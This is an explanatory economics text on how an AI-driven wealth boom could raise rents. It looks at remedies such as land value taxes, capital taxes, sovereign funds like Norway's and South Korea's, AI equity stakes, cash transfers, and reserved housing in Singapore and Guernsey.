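Taxing the ten and giving the money to the ninety leaves total income unchanged, so the rent stays at 57, but the ninety can bid for more space. The land tax raises the households' total income because the landlords who pay it live elsewhere in this example. The households spend 30% of the added income on housing, so the rent rises to 63 and the landlords recover 6 of the 20 they pay. The new homes cost 60 a year each, so no private builder adds them at a rent of 57.

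Reserving 90 units for the ninety fully protects them without new homes or transfers, because the ten can outbid only one another. It works this well only because the example has no outsiders who want to move in.

### Who pays a land value tax

A land value tax is a yearly tax on the value of a site, excluding any buildings on it. In theory, the owner pays all of it. The landlords in the example already charge 57, the highest rent at which 100 households will take the 100 units. A landlord who asks for 77 to cover a tax of 20 will not find a tenant, and one who leaves the unit empty still owes the tax. By contrast, a tax on buildings can deter construction of new flats, and tenants then pay part of the tax through higher rents.

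Future owners escape the tax too. Call the yearly tax rate t. A buyer now earns the rent plus the growth in value minus the tax, so the earlier price formula becomes

P = R/(r − g + t)

With a rent of 10, an interest rate of 5% and rent growth of 1%, the price of land is 250. An annual tax of 1% of the land's price lowers that price to 200. The buyer pays 2 a year in tax but pays 50 less for the land. Whoever owned the land when the government announced the tax bears the whole cost.

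Few places tax land separately, so this theory has had few tests. Seegert (2024) lists Australia, Denmark, Pennsylvania and parts of Indonesia among the places that tax land and buildings at different rates. The best test comes from Denmark, which merged 270 municipalities into 98 in 2007, so neighbouring areas with different land tax rates had to adopt a common one.

*Land Taxes and Housing Prices* (Høj, Rahbek Jørgensen and Schou, 2017) examines 211,209 Danish house sales between 2001 and 2008. The average house price rose by 481,000 kroner between 2003 and 2007 in areas where the tax went up, and by 557,000 kroner where it went down. The paper estimates that an extra yearly tax of 0.1% of a home's price lowered that price by about 4.3%. If buyers expect to pay the tax forever, this implies that they discount future payments at 2.3% a year (0.1 divided by 4.3). Danish government bonds paid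 2.2% after inflation at the time, and 30-year mortgage bonds 3.5%, so the result fits the theory that owners bear the full cost of the tax.

A later study of the same reform contradicts it. In *The Incidence and Efficiency of Land Value Taxation*, Nielsson, Wroblewski and Yding (2024) compared neighbouring municipalities, followed repeat sales of the same homes until 2019, and found no effect on prices. Their estimate is precise enough to rule out full adjustment by any buyer with a discount rate below 8%, and the usual estimates for housing are far lower than that.

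The researchers suspect that tenants paid part of the tax, because Danish rent controls let landlords add tax increases to the rent. Suppose a flat would rent for 57 on the open market, but a cap holds the rent at 40 and the law lets the landlord add a new tax of 10. The tenant pays 50, because moving out would mean paying 57. Without the cap, the landlord would already have been charging 57 and would have had to absorb the tax.

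The later study has the better design, since it compares the same homes over a longer period. But it has no data on rents, and its explanation fits rented flats better than owner-occupied houses, where there is no tenant to charge. The dispute still matters for any city with rent control. San Francisco, for example, lets landlords pass on to tenants part of the property tax increases that pay for voter-approved bonds. A land tax there would need a rule against passing it on.

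Nielsson and colleagues also found that higher land taxes did not increase building, even on empty plots. A land tax by itself therefore shifts gains from landowners to the government without adding homes. A city could add homes by spending the revenue on them or by using it to replace taxes that discourage construction.

### Altman's tax on companies and land

Altman (2021), who imagined house prices halving every two years, also proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, large companies would give the fund new shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of their land's value in dollars. Every adult citizen would receive an equal payment in cash and shares.

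Altman valued American companies at $50 trillion and privately held land at $30 trillion, and assumed both would double in ten years. He then subtracted 15% for the tax's effect on prices, which leaves $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or about $13,500 for each of 250 million adults. Roughly $5,100 of each adult's share would come from land.

The 15% fall in price looks too small for land. Under the price formula, a 2.5% tax lowers the example price by 38%, from 250 to about 154. The fall would be 15% only if the gap between the interest rate and rent growth were about 14 percentage points instead of four. With a 38% fall, land would provide about $3,700 per adult instead of $5,100. That is still substantial, and it would come largely from the people who gain when AI wealth bids up land prices.

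Valuation is a bigger problem for land than for companies. A company can hand over 2.5% of its shares without valuing them, but a landowner has to pay in dollars, so somebody has to value the site. Subtracting the building cost from the sale price works fairly well for the earlier $900,000 flat. If valuers overestimate its $350,000 building cost by 20%, they undervalue the site by $70,000, or 13%. The same mistake on a $400,000 house in open country would leave its $50,000 of land valued at nothing. Altman suggested federal assessors, or local ones who must revalue a whole area when sale prices drift too far from their estimates. If neither worked, he would tax land and buildings together at a lower rate, but that would discourage building.

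The politics are harder still, because recent buyers could lose most of their equity. Someone who bought the $900,000 flat last year might have put down $225,000 and borrowed $675,000. If the tax cut the value of the site by 38%, the flat would be worth about $688,000, and nearly all of the deposit would be gone. Høj and colleagues therefore recommend raising land taxes in small steps. Altman would introduce the full rate only after the economy had grown by 50%.

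Governments may have to compensate owners for a tax that follows prices. When Denmark agreed in 2017 to make housing taxes follow house prices again, it promised rebates to owners who would pay more. In *Housing Taxation Agreement Stabilises House Prices* (2017), Danmarks Nationalbank expected the change to dampen price swings because tax bills would grow during a boom, which they had not done while taxes were frozen. In California, the constitution has since 1978 limited the yearly increase in a home's taxable value to 2% until the home changes hands, so a land tax that followed AI-driven prices would need the voters' consent.

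Some landowners have little cash. In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, Song simulated 200 households and then divided all the land equally among them. When the households with the most money also owned the most land, this lowered the Gini coefficient for access to space from 0.23 to 0.12. When the households with the most money owned the least land, it raised the coefficient from zero to 0.12, because the two inequalities had previously cancelled each other out. A pensioner who owns a San Francisco house and a well-paid engineer who rents are a real example of the second case. A land tax there should probably let pensioners defer payment until they sell.

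### Taxes on capital

Trammell expects that, if machines replace labour, the people who are richest at the start will end up owning nearly everything unless governments tax capital heavily. The tax would have to be steeply progressive, and countries would have to coordinate it because investors can move their money to wherever the tax is lowest. AI makes taxing capital harder because a factory run by robots would not have to be near workers, as factories do today, and could go to any country that offers a low rate. The main advantage of taxing land is that it cannot move.

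Economists also worry that a tax on capital would reduce investment. As long as production needs both machines and workers, fewer machines mean lower wages. If machines can do all the work, wages depend much less on investment, but slower growth would still delay the cheap goods that optimists expect.

The tax economist William Gale raised a third objection in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). Gale liked the idea of making everyone an owner and thought companies and land were good targets. But he said that if a government taxes only those, people will move their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts, and taxing everything means valuing things that are not being sold. A Californian proposal to tax billionaires ran into this difficulty with private companies. According to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, the valuation would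 start from book value, which is the assets in a company's accounts minus its debts. Book value is a poor guide to the worth of an AI start-up whose price depends on future profits. Altman, who spoke at the same seminar, said he was out of his depth on policy and called his own policy predictions "probably bad".

Early in an AI boom, taxing the pay of AI staff may raise more than taxing AI profits. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which AI replaces some workers, others build AI, and the rest, such as nurses, do neither. As AI improves, wages fall for the workers it replaces, grow faster than the economy for those who build it, and keep pace with the economy for the rest. If one company controls AI, its profits are at first too small to compensate the workers who lose out, so the government also has to tax the people who build AI. Later,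 a tax on profits is enough.

If the goal is to keep displaced workers at their old standard of living, the tax on AI builders rises and then falls, because a shrinking share of a growing income covers the cost. If the goal is to give everyone the same percentage gain, the tax has to keep rising. The model has no land, so it understates what a tenant would need. A displaced worker who receives the old wage of 100 is in the same position as one of the ninety, and can rent only 0.53 of a unit at a rent of 57.

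Song proves that redistribution can raise rents. The effect depends on how much of an extra dollar each person spends on space and other unautomated goods, not on who is poorer. In the earlier comparison, the rent was 39 when the ten rich households kept the gains and put a tenth of them into housing, and 57 when all 100 households shared the gains, although the other ninety households were better off in the second case.

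### Saving the boom in a public fund

Norway taxes its oil companies heavily and puts the money into a fund that invests only abroad. According to Bloomingbit, the fund is meant to keep energy income from weakening other industries and to share the gains with future generations. Since 2017, the government's guideline has been to spend about 3% of the fund a year, roughly what it expects the fund to earn after inflation. It may spend more in a recession.

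In the earlier example of a gas field that needs no workers, rent for the country's fixed stock of flats rose by 48% when the country spent all the gas income as it came in. Suppose the government instead puts all the income into foreign shares that earn 3% a year after inflation, and spends that 3% each year. After ten years, the fund holds ten years of gas income, and the government spends three tenths of a year's income annually. Rent is then about 14% higher than before the discovery.

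A tenant who gets none of that spending can buy about 1.5% less than before the discovery, rather than 3% less if the country spends everything. If the government pays the money out equally, that tenant can buy about 16% more. So saving abroad slows the rise in rents, and the dividend makes tenants better off. If the gas lasted 33 years, the yearly payout would match a year's gas income and rents would have caught up with those in the case where the country spends everything, but builders would have had three decades to add homes.

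Norway's spending rule cannot keep private money out of the housing market. House prices there rose much faster than consumer prices between the early 1990s and the late 2010s, as oil workers earned high wages and banks lent freely.

#### South Korea's Future Response Fund

South Korea is creating a fund from the taxes on its chip boom. According to KDI's *2026년 하반기 경제성장전략* (2026), an issue of a monthly that the economic ministries edit together, the fund will save the extra tax revenue and pay for long-term investment in young people, talent, the regions and advanced industries, whereas the government has to spend its ordinary budget within the year. Norway's fund, which Korea sees as a model according to Bloomingbit, has a different purpose because it mainly keeps money out of the country.

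The Future Fund's deposit rule is sound. According to Jun (2026), in *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*, the government deposits any projected tax revenue above the trend based on average growth over the past ten years, and can withdraw money when revenue falls below that trend.

The rule for spending is looser. The September plan put 162.3 trillion won into the fund, according to Financial News' *53 Trillion Won for Youth Housing and Regional Growth* (2026). The government wanted to invest 45.4 trillion won of that, or 28%, in 2027, the fund's first year. It would keep 109.4 trillion won in reserve and use 12.5 trillion of that to issue fewer bonds at home. Issuing fewer bonds cools the economy less than buying foreign shares, because the Korean investors who would have bought the bonds still have their money.

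The National Assembly passed the budget on 2 December. The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026) reports that another 39.2 trillion won of unexpected tax revenue should bring the fund to 201.5 trillion won, or about $151 billion. 임's *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려* (2026) reports that, before the fund opened, the assembly also increased next year's budget by 4.1 trillion won, which the government will take from the fund's reserve. It also reports fears that government debt will grow if the extra revenue stops in 2029.

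ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, had asked for a clear multi-year baseline, a limit on yearly withdrawals, and smaller commitments once chip revenue returns to normal. The ten-year trend provides the baseline. According to the Korean news site Newspim, the law limits how far ministers can change the fund's spending plan on their own and allows spare money to repay government bonds. These rules are weaker than a yearly cap on withdrawals like Norway's.

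Much of the money will stay in the country, so it could add to the spending effect. 임 and 이 (2026) calculated in *45조 미래대응기금, AI보다 현금지원에 1.6조 더 쏟았다* that the September plan set aside more than 7 trillion won for cash and direct support, including child allowances, savings schemes for young people and a basic income in rural areas. That is about an eighth of the 60 trillion won in chip bonuses that the Bank of Korea expects for 2027. The support should raise rents less than the bonuses do, because it goes to people all over the country rather than to buyers around Dongtan.

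The fund also aims to help young people buy homes, according to Reuters. Where builders are slow to add homes, extra money for buyers mostly raises prices. The plan includes 1.4 trillion won for public rental housing, which adds homes, but this is only 3% of the planned investment. The 1.4 trillion won would pay for 3,500 flats if each cost 400 million won to build. South Korea is also setting up a separate 20 trillion won sovereign wealth fund, but The Asia Business Daily's *New ISA Introduced to Promote Long-Term Domestic Stock Investment* says it will focus on advanced industries at home.

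#### A stake for every American

American politicians and companies have proposed funds that would own shares in AI companies. In April, OpenAI proposed a national fund, partly financed by AI companies, that would pay its returns to citizens (Fortune, 2026). *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (Fortune, 2026) reports industry estimates that a donated stake might be between 1% and 5%, while a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would make contributions compulsory.

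A voluntary 5% stake in OpenAI would hardly help people pay rent. At the $1.25 trillion valuation the company was seeking in December, the stake would be worth $62.5 billion. A fund that paid out 3% of this a year could give each American about $5.50. The $13,500 in Altman's proposal depends on taxing every large company and all private land.

### Whether rents absorb cash transfers

With a fixed number of homes, the share of a cash payment that goes to landlords depends on how much of it people spend on housing. If all 100 households receive 20 in cash and spend 30% of it on housing, the rent rises by 6, so landlords get 30% of the payment. If households must spend the 20 on rent on top of what they already pay, the rent rises by the full 20 and they gain nothing.

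Housing benefit is close to the second case. The economist Gabrielle Fack studied a French reform of the early 1990s that extended housing benefit to many more low-income tenants, including students. For each extra euro of benefit, new claimants paid 78 cents more in rent. Fack attributed the increase to a supply of suitable flats that hardly grew.

British evidence on who bears cuts to housing benefit is mixed. Stephen Gibbons and Alan Manning found that landlords bore 60% to 66% of cuts in the 1990s through lower rents, but the Institute for Fiscal Studies found that tenants bore about 89% of the 2011 cuts. Landlords could find other tenants easily by then, which may explain part of the difference. A city with AI wealth also has plenty of other tenants, so landlords there could probably keep most of an increase in housing benefit and pass most of a cut on to tenants.

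Large cash payments have barely raised prices in places where people could produce or bring in more goods. In rural Kenya, Dennis Egger, Johannes Haushofer and colleagues studied payments of about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households across 653 villages. In the villages that received it, the money amounted to more than 15% of the local economy's yearly output, yet prices rose by only about 0.1% on average. Shops and workers had time to serve more customers, and each dollar raised local income by about $2.50. Households that received no payments gained too. But most families in these villages own their homes, so the experiment provides little evidence about tenants in a crowded city.

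A Mexican government programme randomly assigned poor villages to receive boxes of food, cash of similar value, or nothing. Jesse Cunha, Giacomo De Giorgi and Seema Jayachandran found that food prices were about 4% lower in the villages that received boxes than in those that received cash. The boxes added to the local food supply, whereas cash only raised demand. For people who buy their food, the lower prices were worth an additional 11% or so of the transfer. The price difference was larger in remote villages, which outside traders could not easily supply.

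Song shows that giving people a good directly is the cheapest way to guarantee everyone a minimum amount of it. Suppose the government wants each household to have at least five units of a good that costs 2 per unit. Providing them costs 10 per household. If the government gives cash instead and households spend only half of it on the good, it has to give each household 20 to reach the same minimum. The drawback of providing the good is that a household with an urgent bill would rather have the 10 in cash. At the same cost, cash leaves people at least as well off by their own judgement, because they can still buy the five units.

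Song's proof applies to goods that producers can make more of, such as food, electricity and AI services, but not to flats in a crowded city. If a government buys existing flats and gives them to poorer tenants, fewer are left for everyone else. Building new flats adds to the supply, as the food trucks did.

### Reserved homes in Singapore and Guernsey

Singapore combines reserved housing with a great deal of building. Almost four fifths of its residents live in flats that the government's Housing and Development Board built, and about nine in ten of those households own their flat on a 99-year lease. The government could build on this scale because a 1966 law let it force owners to sell their land at low prices. It now owns about 90% of the country's land, so it collects much of the rise in land values.

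In Singapore, only citizens can apply for a new public flat, and couples and families get priority. In recent years, a new four-room flat (three bedrooms) away from the centre has cost roughly S$350,000 before grants. Similar resale flats nearby have often sold for S$500,000 or more, and a private flat of the same size usually costs well over S$1 million. Foreigners can usually buy only private homes, and since 2023 they have paid a 60% purchase tax. A trade agreement exempts American citizens from this tax, which would be a considerable gap if an AI boom made many Americans rich.

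The discount attracts far more applicants to popular projects than there are flats, so a lottery decides who can buy. Winners usually wait three or four years for construction, and after living in the flat for five years they can sell it at the market price. More than 1,000 resale flats sold for at least S$1 million in 2024. The government now requires owners in the best locations to wait ten years before selling and to return part of the subsidy when they do.

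Singapore's success with reserved housing depends on steady building as much as on its rules about who may buy. Those rules did not keep resale prices down when the pandemic closed construction sites and delayed new flats. Resale prices of public flats rose by about half between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, faster than private home prices. Foreigners who could not join the queue for a new flat also faced severe pressure, as private rents rose by almost 30% in 2022 alone.

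Guernsey, an island in the English Channel with about 64,000 people, relies on residency rules alone. It has an Open Market of roughly 1,600 registered homes, about 6% of the total, where wealthy newcomers may live. Only people with long ties to the island or a work permit may live in the rest, the Local Market. A typical Local Market home has recently sold for around £600,000, and a typical Open Market home for about twice that.

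The price gap shows that the barrier keeps out some demand, but local homes are still expensive. At £600,000, a typical home costs about 14 times the median yearly wage. Local Market prices rose by roughly 30% in the early 2020s because well-paid islanders, many in finance, competed for a small number of homes. In an AI boom, the rules would keep out rich newcomers but would not stop the owner of a successful local AI company from outbidding other islanders.

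In Guernsey, an outside investor can buy a Local Market house and let it, but only to a local, so the rent cannot exceed what locals will pay. This rule is easier to enforce than a ban on outside money because officials only have to check who lives at an address. It works less well against speculation, because an investor who expects local incomes to grow can still bid up the purchase price.

Guernsey's system disadvantages people outside it. A nurse who moves to the island for work needs a permit, which usually expires after some years, and must then leave the Local Market. If San Francisco reserved homes in the same way, its current nurses would be less likely to be outbid by the next wave of AI millionaires, but the system wouldn't protect the nurses who later replaced them.
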